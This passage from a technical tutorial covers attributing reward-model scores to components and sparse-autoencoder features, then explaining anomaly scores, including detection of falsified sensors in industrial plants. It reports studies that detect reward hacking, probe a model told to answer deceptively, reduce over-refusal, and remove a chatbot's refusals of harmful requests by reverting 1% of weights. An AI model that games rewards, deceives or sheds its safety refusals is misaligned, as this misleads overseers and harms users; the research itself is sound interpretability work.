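Redundancy can't explain the result for mlp_L31, which has the largest contribution. Only the norm and the weights w come after it, so no later component could compensate. If we replace its output at the last token, the score must change by the difference in its direct contribution, apart from the effect of the norm. To cancel that change, the norm would have to rescale everything else by exactly the right amount.

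A more likely explanation is that direct contributions use only the last token of each answer, while patching doesn't align the last tokens when the answers differ in length. Patching copies outputs position by position from the start of the text and stops where the shorter text ends. If the better answer is longer, copying stops before its last token. Patching mlp_L31 then has no effect, because no later attention sublayer can carry information from the other tokens to the last one. If the better answer is shorter, its last token receives an output from partway through the other answer.

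The relay network is enough to explain the results for the early layers. The first MLP processes every token in the text, and all later layers build on its output. Its direct contribution includes only what it adds at the last token in the direction of w, which leaves out most of its influence. McGrath and colleagues (2023) also found that ablating early layers had large effects, even though these layers had almost no direct effect on the output.

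The effect of 30.31 is also suspiciously large. Patching replaces information about the better answer with information about the worse one, so we would expect it to change the score by roughly the average gap between two answers, which was 6.4 for Skywork-Reward in the helpfulness category. At most positions the two answers contain different words, so patching the first MLP combines the embedding of one word with the MLP's output for another. Such combinations never occur in normal use, and part of the effect probably comes from the disruption they cause.

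A larger study, *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026), supports the relay explanation. The researchers intervened in 41 language models that judge other models' answers. The correlation between attribution and causal effect was 0.31, and 82% of the causal effect passed through later components. These judges give a verdict in words instead of a score, so the numbers may not apply to reward models. Still, a weak positive correlation across 41 models is better evidence than six single pairs, and it suggests that the negative correlations for Skywork-Reward are not typical.

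Mukherjee and Sitaram also found that patching the residual stream could reverse a verdict starting at a median of 58% of the way through the network, but the verdict became readable from the residual stream only at a median of 91%. The preference in Skywork-Reward may likewise develop well before the 90% mark, in a form that later layers can use but that w doesn't detect.

An experiment could distinguish between the explanations. If we patch mlp_L31 at the last token only, using its output from the last token of the other answer, the patch should reproduce the difference in its direct contributions, apart from the effect of the norm. Later components could compensate for patches to mlp_L29 and mlp_L30, so for these we could record whether the later components' contributions change after the patch. If they stay the same, there is no self-repair except through the norm.

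### Matryoshka attribution

Patching one component at a time can miss backups, but a network with 64 sublayers has 2⁶⁴ possible groups to patch, too many to test. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for a single ordering of the components. For any k, we keep the first k components as they are and replace the outputs of the others with those from a contrasting input. A good ordering preserves the original behaviour as well as possible for every k. The method is named after Russian dolls because each group of kept components fits inside the next.

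The method learns a score sᵢ for each component. All scores start at zero, and training repeats four steps:

1. Draw a random k and a pair of contrasting inputs.
2. Give each component a weight αᵢ = σ(sᵢ + c), where σ is the S-shaped function from the first section and c makes the weights add up to k.
3. Run the network on the first input, but replace each component's output with αᵢ times that output plus (1 − αᵢ) times its output on the second input.
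4. Measure how well the network still gives the answer for the first input, and adjust the scores by gradient descent to improve it.

Arora and colleagues prove that after one step of plain gradient descent, the expected scores match a form of integrated gradients. Further training tests the components in combination, which can correct that first estimate.

The backup network shows why this could help. Suppose it also has a hundred components that do nothing. Ablating any one of the 102 components doesn't change the score. But keeping either of the two useful layers preserves the whole score of 5, so the best ordering starts with one of them.

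The method ranked first on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark leaderboard, with an average score of 5.6 compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. The benchmark keeps between 0.1% and 100% of a language model's components and measures how much of the model's preference for the right answer remains. A method would score about 1 if the components it selected preserved that preference exactly at every size. Higher scores mean that the partial networks had a stronger preference for the right answer than the full network, which can happen when the omitted components reduced that preference. The result therefore shows that the method is very good at finding components that favour an answer, but it does not show that those components reproduce the network's original output.

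Arora and colleagues recognise this weakness and add a second measure, which counts how often the partial network still favours the right answer and gives small groups more weight. On this measure, integrated gradients did almost as well as Matryoshka attribution and sometimes slightly better. Matryoshka attribution overtook it when training sampled small values of k more often, but then did somewhat worse on the first measure.

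The new method's rankings differed from the weaker gradient methods' rankings mainly for MLPs and were largely the same for attention heads. Patching one component at a time gave rankings similar to the new method's, so backup components may have had little effect on the overall order on these tasks.

The training objective can be any number that measures the behaviour of interest. In another experiment, Arora and colleagues used an automatic judge's ratings to rank the changes that fine-tuning had made to the weights of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a chatbot model. Restoring 1% of the weights to their earlier values removed most of the model's refusals of harmful requests, and its accuracy on a set of maths problems fell only from 81% to 79.5%. The gap between a reward model's scores for two answers could also serve as the objective, although they did not test reward models.

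The learned scores rank the components but don't measure their shares of the output. The scores have no unit, and adding the same constant to all of them leaves the ranking unchanged. To measure an amount, we can keep the first k components in the ranking, replace the rest and report how much of the gap between two answers remains. This amount applies to the k components together, and dividing it among them raises the same problem as dividing a product between two features.

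## Contributions of learned features

Attributing a reward to layers and attention heads shows where in the network the reward arises. A developer usually wants to know what in the answer raised it, and can learn little about that from a large contribution by the last MLP. The sparse autoencoders (SAEs) from the first section can help, because some of their learned features correspond to things people can recognise in a text, such as an apology or a web address.

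An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation h, a list of perhaps 4,000 numbers, into a much longer list of feature strengths f₁, f₂, …, most of which are zero. The decoder has a fixed direction dᵢ for every feature, which is a vector as long as h, and adds up the directions multiplied by their strengths. The result is close to h but not equal to it, so

h = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + c + e

where c is a constant vector and e is the reconstruction error. Training makes e as small as possible while keeping most strengths at zero. Some SAEs do this with a penalty on the strengths, and others, known as TopK SAEs, keep only the k largest.

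### The scorecard and its error term

If h is the vector that enters a linear head, after any final normalisation, we can substitute this sum into r = w·h + b:

r = Σ fᵢ(w·dᵢ) + (w·c + b) + w·e

Each feature contributes its strength times w·dᵢ, a fixed number that we can compute once for the whole dictionary. Here is an invented example:

| Term | Strength | w·d | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
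| Worked solution | 4 | 0.3 | +1.2 |
| Polite closing | 3 | 0.3 | +0.9 |
| Repeated text | 2 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| Constant | | | +0.5 |
| Error | | | +0.8 |
| Score | | | 3.0 |

The rows add up to the score of 3.0 only because one of them is the error, which contributes 0.8. More than a quarter of the score is therefore not attributed to any learned feature.

The error can account for a larger share of the difference between two answers' scores than of either score alone. Suppose a better answer scores 3.0, with 1.7 from features, 0.5 from the constant and 0.8 from the error. A worse answer scores 1.0, with 0.9 from features, 0.5 from the constant and −0.4 from the error. The constant cancels when we subtract, so the gap of 2.0 consists of 0.8 from features and 1.2 from the error.

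A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a small error in the score. If h = (10, 1) and the SAE returns (10, 0), the squared error is only about 1% of the squared length of h. But if w = (0, 3), the score depends entirely on the second entry of h, which the SAE has replaced with 0.

*PhysSAE* (Patil, R A and Honnavar, 2026) trained SAEs on the last hidden layer of networks that solve physical equations, such as the heat equation. Only a linear step follows that layer, so subtracting fᵢdᵢ from it changes the output by exactly fᵢ(w·dᵢ). A feature's direct contribution is therefore the same as its ablation effect, though the two can differ greatly for earlier layers. The same algebra holds for a random direction with a random strength, so it is not evidence that a feature means anything.

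### Training the SAE to preserve the score

One way to shrink the error term is to penalise it directly. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, train their SAE to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(w·h − w·ĥ)²

where ĥ is the reconstruction and λ sets the importance of the second term. In the example with (10, 1), the lost number costs 1 in the first term and 9λ in the second.

Their scorecard describes a substitute for the original reward model, which they assume an auditor can't access. They collect answers from a chatbot before and after reward training, then train a new reward network to distinguish one answer by the later chatbot from four by the earlier one. In tests against five known reward models, the new network's scores had rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.89 with the originals' scores. The new network and the original preferred the same answer in a pair 84% to 88% of the time.

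To look for reward hacking, Beigi and colleagues start with a few hundred answers known to have earned undeserved high rewards. They flag every feature whose average contribution to the reward for these answers is positive and more than two standard deviations above its usual level. For answers that exploited a preference for length, they find 22 such features, with labels including verbosity, restatement and padding.

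The flagged features' total contribution is a good detector of hacked answers. It ranked a hacked answer above an ordinary one 86% to 91% of the time in three settings, compared with 58% to 79% for the raw reward and for simple rules such as length. When further training penalised the features linked to excessive caution, the share of harmless requests that the chatbot refused fell from 23.4% to 8.2%.

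These results show that the features are useful, but not that the error term is small. Beigi and colleagues don't report how much of the score remains unexplained, or how the SAE performs without the extra term. An SAE could also satisfy that term by learning one feature in the direction of w. That feature would contribute nearly the whole score without helping to explain it.

### Putting the head on the features

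Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, remove the error term by changing the model. They call their design SARM, and build it in four steps:

1. Take a language model and train a TopK SAE on the activations halfway through it, using only the last token of each sentence in a large collection of web text.
2. Discard the decoder and all the later layers.
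3. Attach a linear head directly to the feature strengths, so that the score is r = Σ fᵢwᵢ.
4. Train the head and the remaining layers on pairs of answers that people have compared, while keeping the encoder fixed.

The feature contributions now account for the whole score, with no error term, because anything the encoder misses can't affect the score. The list of contributions can still be long, because the SAE keeps up to 192 active features in the version built from an 8-billion-parameter model. The contributions also explain only the new model's scores, so a developer can't use them to find out why an existing reward model gave a particular score.

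We would expect a model to lose accuracy when it has to pass everything through a sparse list of features. On RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark mentioned earlier, the results were mixed:

| Reward model | Built from | Score |
|---|---|---|
| SARM | First half of an 8B model | 73.6 |
| SARM, with the SAE trained on all tokens | First half of an 8B model | 71.5 |
| SARM, with a random layer in place of the trained encoder | First half of an 8B model | 68.4 |
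| Skywork-Llama-8B | Whole 8B model | 71.8 |
| ArmoRM | Whole 8B model | 66.5 |
| SARM | First three quarters of a 3B model | 64.2 |
| SARM | First half of a 3B model | 62.5 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that interpretability does not reduce quality. The larger SARM beats Skywork-Llama-8B, an ordinary reward model, overall but does slightly worse on factual accuracy and safety. About 70% of its lead comes from one of the six categories, which tests questions with several equally good answers. The smaller versions score far lower, but the comparison includes no ordinary 3B reward model, so we can't tell how much of the shortfall comes from the sparse features and how much from the smaller language model. Training an ordinary head on the same half of the same network with the same data would be a fairer test.

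The depth at which the SAE is attached affects the score more than the size of its dictionary does. Attaching the SAE a quarter of the way through the 3B model gave a score of only 36.2. Doubling the number of features or varying how many could be active at once changed the score by less than 1 point.

### A different dictionary gives a different scorecard

Even a scorecard without any error is not the only possible one. Suppose h = (1.4, 1.4) and w = (2, 1), so the score is 4.2. Each of these dictionaries reproduces h, apart from rounding:

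| Directions | Strengths | Contributions |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1.4 and 1.4 | 2.8 and 1.4 |
| (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) | 1 and 1 | 2.0 and 2.2 |
| (0.71, 0.71) | 1.98 | 4.2 |

The network and its output are the same in every row. The dictionary an SAE learns depends on the other activations in its training data, the number of features it can represent, and its random initialization.

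A larger dictionary often splits a general feature into several specific ones. In the invented scorecard, "repeated text" might become "repeated sentence" at −0.25 and "punctuation after a repeat" at −0.15. The total is unchanged, but each contribution is smaller, so a list of the largest contributions may omit both.

Specific features can also absorb part of a general one. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) describes a feature for words that start with L, which may stay at zero for "lion" because another feature already covers that word. A scorecard would then show no contribution from the initial letter, even though "lion" starts with L.

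Paulo and Belrose measured how much the random starting point alone changes the features an SAE learns. They trained pairs of SAEs on the same data and counted a feature as shared if its closest match in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means the same direction. For Llama 3 8B, 30% of about 131,000 features were shared, compared with 42% of about 33,000 for a much smaller model. TopK SAEs, the kind used in both IR³ and SARM, were less consistent than SAEs trained with a penalty on feature strengths. In the physics networks of Patil and colleagues, 1% to 2% of features met the same threshold.

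Dictionary learning, an older family of methods for finding sparse sums, often recovers the same directions on every run. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) contrasts this with SAEs, noting that a second training run can change both the concepts and their strengths.

The instability may matter less for the score than these percentages suggest. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs with about 16,000 features each on GPT-2. On average, a feature from one SAE reappeared in about 75% of the others. Most features recurred in nearly every run, while a smaller group almost never did. Reconstructing activations and predicting the next word depended mostly on the stable features. Many of the unstable features responded to word fragments or punctuation.

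Together, the unstable features covered nearly the same region of activation space in every run, so they were not just noise. Similarly, the individual contributions in the first two rows of the table differ, but both rows total 4.2. Reporting one contribution for a group of related features may therefore be safer than reporting one for each feature. Gerasimov and colleagues also built a more stable dictionary by pooling features from several runs and keeping those that recurred most often, with no apparent loss in reconstruction. They did not test reward models, so anyone auditing one should train at least two SAEs and check which scorecard entries recur across them.

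### Removing features to test their effects

*Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) tested features by removing them from a 7-billion-parameter reward model. The study trained SAEs on six layers well before the head, so a feature's effect had to pass through later layers and the w·d formula did not apply. It used a gradient approximation to pick 300 candidates out of 32,000 features per layer, then removed each one and reran the rest of the network.

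Many of the effects were large and easy to understand. One feature responded to "I don't know", and removing it raised the reward for one answer from 4.79 to 6.02. Other features lowered the reward for web addresses, even where an address would be useful. This penalty comes from the training data, in which a reader of the study counted 940 comparisons where only the rejected answer contained "https://" and 199 where only the preferred answer did.

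But removing features usually closed only part of a gap in reward:

| Difference between answers | Features removed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated text | One for the repetition, one for punctuation after it, then a few more | Most of the gap closed, but not all |
| Web addresses | Five, for parts such as "https", "/" and ".com" | Gap remained |
| "Thank you. No problem!" added to a correct answer | Four | Reward fell, but reached the original level in only two of the altered versions |
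| Admitting a mistake and agreeing with the user | Three | Reward fell, but not far enough |

The study gives no overall percentage and does not establish where the rest of each gap came from. It could have come from reconstruction error, further split features, or later layers that compensated for the removal. The study's SAEs also became worse towards the end of the network, which is a concern for scorecards because the exact formula requires an SAE at the last layer. One of the study's suggestions was to train SAEs on differences in reward as well as on reconstruction, which is similar to the extra term in IR³.

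A feature can matter to a linear readout without affecting what the network does. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe, a linear readout that researchers attach to a network, in this case to detect whether a statement is true. A probe computes w·h just as a reward head does, but the network does not use the result. They instructed a language model to answer true-or-false questions deceptively, then ranked the features of an SAE by the size of w·d for the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's own answer was to each feature. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

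They then removed sets of 16 features and counted how often the model's answer changed:

| Features removed | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| Chosen by w·d and strength together | 17.6% |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% |
| Largest w·d for the probe | 6.1% |
| Highest sensitivity of the model's answer | 5.4% |
| Random | 0.8% |

With 54 features that ranked high on both lists, 27% of answers changed. Removing the probe's whole direction changed 18.1%, so the direction does influence behaviour. Choosing features by w·d alone failed because w·d is only a weight, and a feature's contribution also depends on how active it is, as the first section explains.

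The experiment covers one model and one layer. A reward head also differs from a probe because its output is the score, so at the last layer fᵢ(w·dᵢ) is the feature's actual effect on the score. Tiwari and colleagues' result is still a reason not to rank a reward model's features by their weights in the head. It also means a feature that contributes a lot to the reward need not drive the behaviour of a chatbot trained on that reward. We would have to intervene in the chatbot to find out whether it does.

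### What a label establishes

The numbers in a scorecard come from the network, but the feature names are interpretations of example texts. In SARM, a language model reads texts that activate a feature and writes a short description. *SAFER* (2025), an earlier study of reward models, also rates how relevant each feature is to safety and keeps only those with the top rating of 5. A good description shows that the sampled texts have something in common, but the feature may also respond to texts that don't fit the description, or fail to respond to many that do.

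Zhang and colleagues' examples show how loosely a label can fit its feature. They label one feature "ethical considerations", and it has a positive weight in the head, but one of its three example texts is "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." A developer who saw only the label might believe that the model rewards ethical care, when part of the feature's contribution could be for a polite closing. The features labeled "calculations and programming" and "general advice" share an example, a sentence about reusable code.

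A better check is whether someone who has only the label can predict where the feature will be active. Paulo and Belrose ran this check on each feature with 100 texts that activated it and 100 that did not, and the average score was 0.72 out of 1. Some features with scores above 0.85 had no close match in the SAE from the other run, so an accurate label doesn't show that the feature is a natural unit of the network. Gerasimov and colleagues cite a study in which automatic labelling produced plausible descriptions even for networks with random weights.

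Labels that refer to quality need particular care. Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, trained an SAE on 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward attempts at reasoning problems. A small set of its features separated the two groups cleanly, but much of the separation reflected whether the solution was complete rather than how good the reasoning was. A final answer appeared in a box in 99% of the high-reward attempts, compared with 69% of the others. A classifier given only the length, whether the reasoning section was closed and whether there was a boxed answer could rank a high-reward attempt above a low-reward one about 70% of the time. The study is small and reports single training runs, but this check takes little effort and would suit any feature with a label like "helpful" or "honest".

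The most direct test of a feature's label is to write new text with the property it describes and see whether the feature and the score respond as predicted. When the 2024 study tested its reward model this way, adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer raised the reward, as the label implied. Features that seemed to stand for film titles and famous people failed the test because prompts built around such names did not have the expected effect. The study suggests that these features may respond to items in a list instead.

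## Explaining a prediction error feature by feature

The methods so far attribute either a single output of the network or the difference between two outputs. Someone who monitors a machine or a building more often needs to explain a prediction residual, the difference between the predicted and actual values.

Many monitoring systems use a model that reproduces its own input. An autoencoder, for example, is a network that compresses the input into a few numbers and then rebuilds it. Developers train it on normal data only, so it usually rebuilds normal inputs well and unusual ones badly. The anomaly score adds up the squared errors of all the features:

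e(x) = (x₁ − x̂₁)² + … + (x_d − x̂_d)²

where x̂ᵢ is the rebuilt value of feature i. The system raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. Since the score has one term per feature, it is tempting to read each term as that feature's share of the blame. The terms even satisfy completeness.

### How errors spread to healthy features

Suppose three sensors measure the same temperature and normally agree, and the model rebuilds each reading as the mean of all three. One sensor breaks, and the readings become (3, 0, 0). The mean is 1, so the squared errors are 4, 1 and 1. The two healthy sensors get a third of the total of 6, because the broken one raised their rebuilt values.

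With only two sensors, readings of (3, 0) give each sensor a squared error of 2.25. An even split may be the best any method can do, since nothing in the data shows which sensor is wrong.

A healthy feature can even have the largest error. Principal component analysis (PCA), a linear method, rebuilds data from a few main directions of variation. Suppose x₁ is normally twice x₂, so PCA rebuilds every pair as the nearest pair with that ratio. If a fault raises x₁ from 0 to 5 while x₂ stays at 0, PCA rebuilds the pair as (4, 2). The squared errors are 1 for x₁ and 4 for x₂, so the healthy feature gets 80% of the score. Rescaling the features to the same spread would make the errors equal, but we still couldn't tell which feature is at fault.

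In *Shapley Values of Reconstruction Errors of PCA for Explaining Anomaly Detection*, Takeishi (2019) measured how often this goes wrong, using 11 specifications of cars released in 2004. He fitted PCA to 300 cars, then took 87 others and replaced one specification at a time with the highest value among them. The altered feature had the largest squared error in only 32% of the 957 trials. In one trial he altered a car's weight, and the largest error was in its engine size. No method could have reached 100%, because some cars already had the highest value or one close to it.

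Comparing each feature's error with its usual size takes little computation and keeps a permanently noisy sensor from always ranking first. Residual Explanation, which David Oliveira and colleagues proposed in 2021, takes a similar approach by analysing deviations in the rebuilt features. It takes much less computation than SHAP and did better on data from a heavy-haul railway. But correcting for usual size doesn't help with the three temperature sensors, because their usual errors are the same and the ratio stays at 4 to 1 to 1.

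### Shapley values of the anomaly score

A feature's Shapley value reflects its effect on the whole score, including the errors it causes in other features. As with any Shapley value, we have to choose what to substitute for an absent feature.

For the readings (3, 0, 0), setting absent sensors to 0 gives the broken sensor a Shapley value of 6 and the others 0, because the score is 6 whenever the broken reading is present and 0 otherwise. But this works only because 0 happens to be the correct temperature. If the correct temperature is 10 and the readings are (13, 10, 10), a sensor set to 0 differs from the others far more than the broken one does, and the Shapley values become 26, −10 and −10.

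Takeishi and Kawahara (2020), in *On Anomaly Interpretation via Shapley Values*, avoid a fixed replacement. They define v(S) as the lowest score that the model can give if the features in S keep their values and the others can move to any nearby value. If we allow the sensors to move as far as necessary, the scores are:

- One sensor known: the other two can copy it, so the score is 0.
- Both healthy sensors known: the third can copy them, so the score is 0.
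- The broken sensor and one healthy sensor known: the best value for the third is halfway between them, and the score is 4.5.
- All three known: the score is 6.

The broken sensor therefore adds 0 if it comes first, 4.5 if second and 6 if last, for an average of 3.5. A healthy sensor adds 0 if first, 2.25 on average if second and 1.5 if last, for an average of 1.25.

| Method | Readings (3, 0, 0) | Readings (13, 10, 10) |
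|---|---|---|
| Squared errors | 4, 1, 1 | 4, 1, 1 |
| Shapley values, absent sensors set to 0 | 6, 0, 0 | 26, −10, −10 |
| Shapley values, absent sensors minimise the score | 3.5, 1.25, 1.25 | 3.5, 1.25, 1.25 |

The minimising version no longer depends on where zero lies, but it now assigns 2.5 of the 6 to the healthy sensors, which is more than their squared errors. When the calculation includes only the broken sensor and a healthy one, their readings differ and neither is more suspect.

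Takeishi's earlier method used the expected score given the known features, which he calculated exactly by modelling normal data as a multivariate Gaussian distribution. If healthy sensors agree almost perfectly, this method also divides the score in the proportions 3.5, 1.25 and 1.25, because a missing sensor's expected reading is the mean of the known readings.

In the car data, the Shapley values ranked the altered feature first in 48% of trials, compared with 32% for the squared errors, and among the top three in 80%, compared with 61%. The gains were similar when Takeishi used the lowest value instead of the highest.

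Takeishi and Kawahara tested their method on six datasets with up to 274 features. Finding the minimum for every set would have taken too long, so they solved the minimization only for the empty set and each single feature, then averaged those solutions for the larger sets. They added noise to one feature of a normal example and scored each method by the reciprocal of the altered feature's rank, which is 1 for first place and ½ for second.

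For a score based on an autoencoder's reconstruction errors, Takeishi and Kawahara's method and the plain errors both averaged about 0.72 across the datasets. For a score that measures how improbable an example is under a mixture of normal distributions, their method averaged 0.78, while scoring each feature separately averaged about 0.5. They suggest that the simple approach did well in some cases because the noise they added was unrelated to the other features. The plain errors are still a reasonable first check for an autoencoder, since they take no extra computation.

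### Explaining what the autoencoder expected

Antwarg, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Anomalies Detected by Autoencoders Using SHAP*, start from the features with the largest errors and look for the reasons the autoencoder expected other values. Their method has three steps:

1. Select the features with the largest errors until they account for a chosen part of the total, such as 80%.
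2. For each selected feature, use KernelSHAP to attribute its rebuilt value to the other features.
3. Compare the rebuilt value with the actual one. Features that pushed the rebuilt value away from the actual value contributed to the anomaly, and features that pushed it closer offset the anomaly.

Their example is a prescription for a large amount of painkillers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the amount is 1, but the autoencoder reconstructs it as 0.01. The patient is 30, has no illnesses and got another prescription five days earlier, all of which lowered the reconstructed amount. A recent car accident raised it. This list is more useful to an investigator than the feature name "drug amount" alone.

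They also tried the simpler approach of applying SHAP to the total score. In most cases, the features with the highest SHAP values also had the largest errors.

To test the method, they built autoencoders by hand for data in which x₅ = x₁ + x₂, then replaced some values of x₅ with random numbers. Suppose x₁ is 0.35 and x₂ is 0.24, so x₅ should be 0.59, but it was replaced with 0.90. One autoencoder rebuilds x₅ as x₁ + x₂ and has an error of 0.31 in x₅. Another rebuilds x₁ as x₅ − x₂, which is 0.66, and has the same error in x₁. Both rebuild normal data perfectly, so which feature shows the error depends on which autoencoder the developers use.

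Antwarg and colleagues count an explanation as correct if it includes all three features across the autoencoders. Explanations failed this test for only 7 of the 5,000 anomalies, and for none when KernelSHAP used more background examples. The method is therefore good at finding a broken relationship, but the test does not show that the method can identify which feature broke it.

The evidence from real data is weaker. In credit card transactions, replacing the features the method identified with their average values lowered the mean anomaly score from 0.0252 to 0.0173. Replacing randomly chosen features lowered it to 0.0181, so most of the drop didn't depend on which features were chosen. Experts at a car manufacturer used the method to review 114 suspicious warranty claims, and the four who gave interviews said it showed them where to start. The study had no comparison group that received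 only a list of the largest errors.

### When the observed value drops out

An autoencoder's prediction residuals involve only its inputs, but in ordinary regression the observed value y is not an input, which creates another problem. The model from the first section predicted that a house would sell for 260 thousand dollars, and it sold for 275 thousand. To explain the difference, it seems natural to apply an attribution method to f(x) − y instead of f(x).

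Idé and Abe prove that subtracting y makes no difference for three popular methods, because y enters only as a constant. It doesn't change integrated gradients or Shapley values, just as subtracting 1,000 from the auction price didn't. LIME fits a linear model to the network's outputs near the input and uses its slopes as the attributions, so subtracting y changes only the intercept.

Compared with the typical house, area adds 40 to the prediction and age adds 15. These contributions don't depend on the sale price, so they explain why the model predicted 260 but not why the buyer paid a different amount.

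The proofs depend on the form f(x) − y. If we explain the squared error (f(x) − y)² instead, y no longer cancels. With the typical house as the baseline, the Shapley values are:

| Sale price | Area, for f(x) − y | Age, for f(x) − y | Area, for (f(x) − y)² | Age, for (f(x) − y)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 275 | +40 | +15 | −3,400 | −1,275 |
| 200 | +40 | +15 | +2,600 | +975 |

For the sale at 275, both features move the prediction closer to the price, so they reduce the squared error. For the sale at 200, they move it further away. The Shapley values of the squared error therefore depend on the observed price, which is also why Shapley values of the autoencoder's score can depend on its errors. But the values for the squared error are in thousands of dollars squared, and they explain why the error differs from the error the model would make if it predicted the typical house's price. An owner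 who wants to know what was unusual about this sale still has no direct answer.

### Likelihood compensation

Idé, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2021), in *Anomaly Attribution with Likelihood Compensation*, approach the problem from the other direction. They keep the observed value and look for the smallest plausible change to the inputs that would have made it likely. If δᵢ is the change to feature i, the method minimises

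(y − f(x + δ))² / (2σ²) + ½λ Σ δᵢ² + ν Σ |δᵢ|

Here σ is the usual size of the model's errors for similar inputs, so a gap that is normal for the model requires little correction. The term with λ keeps the changes small, and the term with ν sets unnecessary ones to exactly zero. The features should first be rescaled so that each has a standard deviation of 1.

Suppose the standard deviations are 20 square metres for area and 10 years for age, and we keep the garage fixed. With a very small λ and ν = 0, the method changes the sale at 275 by +6.6 square metres and −1.2 years, so the price would have been normal for a slightly larger and newer house. It changes the sale at 200 by −26 square metres and +4.9 years. If we use a small ν instead of λ, the method changes only the area, by +7.5 square metres for the sale at 275, because changing area by one standard deviation affects the price more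 than changing age by one standard deviation.

These numbers are in square metres and years, so they have no common total and are not contributions in the usual sense. In a linear model, we can multiply them by the weights to convert them to money. For the sale at 275, area accounts for about 13.2 of the missing 15 and age for about 1.8.

The method only requires running the model on chosen inputs. It starts near δ = 0, estimates the slopes from small changes, and adjusts δ step by step until the model's output matches the observed value or the penalties outweigh any further improvement. It can also stop where the slope is zero, even if the output still differs from the observed value.

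Idé and colleagues tested likelihood compensation on a function shaped like a Mexican hat, with one observed value above the surface and one below it at the same input. Shapley values and LIME gave the same scores for both observations, while the likelihood compensation changed sign. On Boston housing data with 13 features, likelihood compensation took several seconds per case on a laptop, compared with about an hour for exact Shapley values.

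The choice of method may affect the signs of the attributions more than which features rank as important. Idé and Abe compared the methods on the five most anomalous cases in each of three datasets. For each case, the quarter of features that likelihood compensation ranked highest overlapped with the quarter that Shapley values ranked highest by 67% to 80% on average. This makes sense because a feature with a strong effect on the output often has a large contribution and also needs only a small change to correct the prediction. On California house prices, however, the signs from likelihood compensation matched those from LIME only 48% of the time.

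Likelihood compensation assumes that changing the inputs can sensibly explain the prediction error. If the house sold for 200 because the buyer was a relative, the method would still account for the price by making the house smaller and older. Idé and Abe acknowledge that the problem has no proper answer if the observed value is badly wrong.

### Locating errors in machine recordings

An error can be easy to locate in the score even when its source is unclear. *Toward Faithful Explanations in Acoustic Anomaly Detection* (Elrashid, Deschênes and colleagues, 2026) compares two autoencoders on ten-second recordings of an industrial wood planer, in which a board sometimes breaks, gets stuck or is unevenly thick. One is an ordinary autoencoder, and the other is a masked autoencoder, which learns by filling in hidden patches of the sound's frequency pattern. For each autoencoder, the researchers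 mapped the squared errors and made further maps with five gradient-based methods, including integrated gradients.

Experts had marked the seconds in which they could hear the problem in 46 recordings. The masked autoencoder's maps matched these marks better than the ordinary autoencoder's with every method. Its best F-score was 0.63 (1 is a perfect match), compared with 0.55 for the ordinary autoencoder. It was slightly worse at detecting anomalies, but the difference was smaller than the variation between training runs.

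Elrashid and colleagues also replaced the parts of each recording that a map highlighted with the autoencoder's rebuilt version, then ran the autoencoder again. Their faithfulness score is

1 − (error after the replacement) / (error before it)

with negative values counted as zero. The masked autoencoder's error map did best when it highlighted only the most anomalous few percent of the recording. This test probably favours error maps, because they select exactly the parts where the recording and its rebuilt version differ most.

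We apply the same test to the temperature sensors. For readings of (3, 0, 0), replacing the broken reading with its rebuilt value of 1 lowers the score from 6 to 0.67, so the faithfulness is 0.89. Replacing a healthy reading gives a faithfulness of only 0.22. But with two sensors that read (3, 0), replacing either reading gives 0.75. The test shows that the error depends on a reading, but this doesn't mean the reading is wrong.

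### Attacks on industrial plants

In an industrial plant, errors spread through the machinery as well as through the model. An attacker who falsifies one sensor's reading can make pumps and valves react, which changes what other sensors correctly report. By the time the alarm sounds, many features the attacker never touched may have truly abnormal values.

In *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection* (2024), Fung, Zeng and Bauer tested how well attribution methods find the falsified feature. They used 156 manipulations of sensors and actuators (devices that control a process, such as valves). The data came from two real water systems in Singapore and a simulated chemical plant. The detectors included three types of neural network that predict a system's next state from the previous 50 time steps.

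An earlier study reported that the largest errors correctly located eight of ten attacks. In this larger test, the feature with the largest error at the moment of detection was the manipulated one in only 24% to 39% of the attacks each network detected. When features were ranked by error, the manipulated one was on average in the top 14% to 19%. Three attribution methods, including SHAP, ranked it lower, with average positions between 19% and 26%.

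Timing caused much of the problem. In one attack on a chemical sensor, the network raised the alarm more than 100 seconds after the manipulation began, by which time the plant had already reacted. If detection came very early, the 50 time steps contained mostly normal data. Fung and colleagues therefore repeated the test with data that started exactly when the attack did. The average position for LEMNA, a relative of LIME designed for security, improved from about 24% to between 8% and 11%. The plain errors averaged 15% to 18%, which was worse. An operator wouldn't know when the attack began, but an investigator might be able to work it out afterwards from stored data.

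Averaging the plain errors with the scores from two attribution methods, and giving those methods more weight for actuators, worked better than any single method. It also worked better when the start of the attack was unknown, although the best results came from waiting 25 to 50 seconds after the alarm. Small manipulations and manipulations of on-off actuators remained difficult to attribute.

Fung and colleagues also surveyed seven people who work with industrial control systems. On a scale from 1 to 5, respondents gave an average rating of 2.0 to a list of two features that misses the manipulated one 40% of the time, and 3.1 to a list of 20 that misses it 10% of the time. A longer list of features to check may therefore be more useful than a single feature that is often the wrong one.

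### A cause outside the inputs

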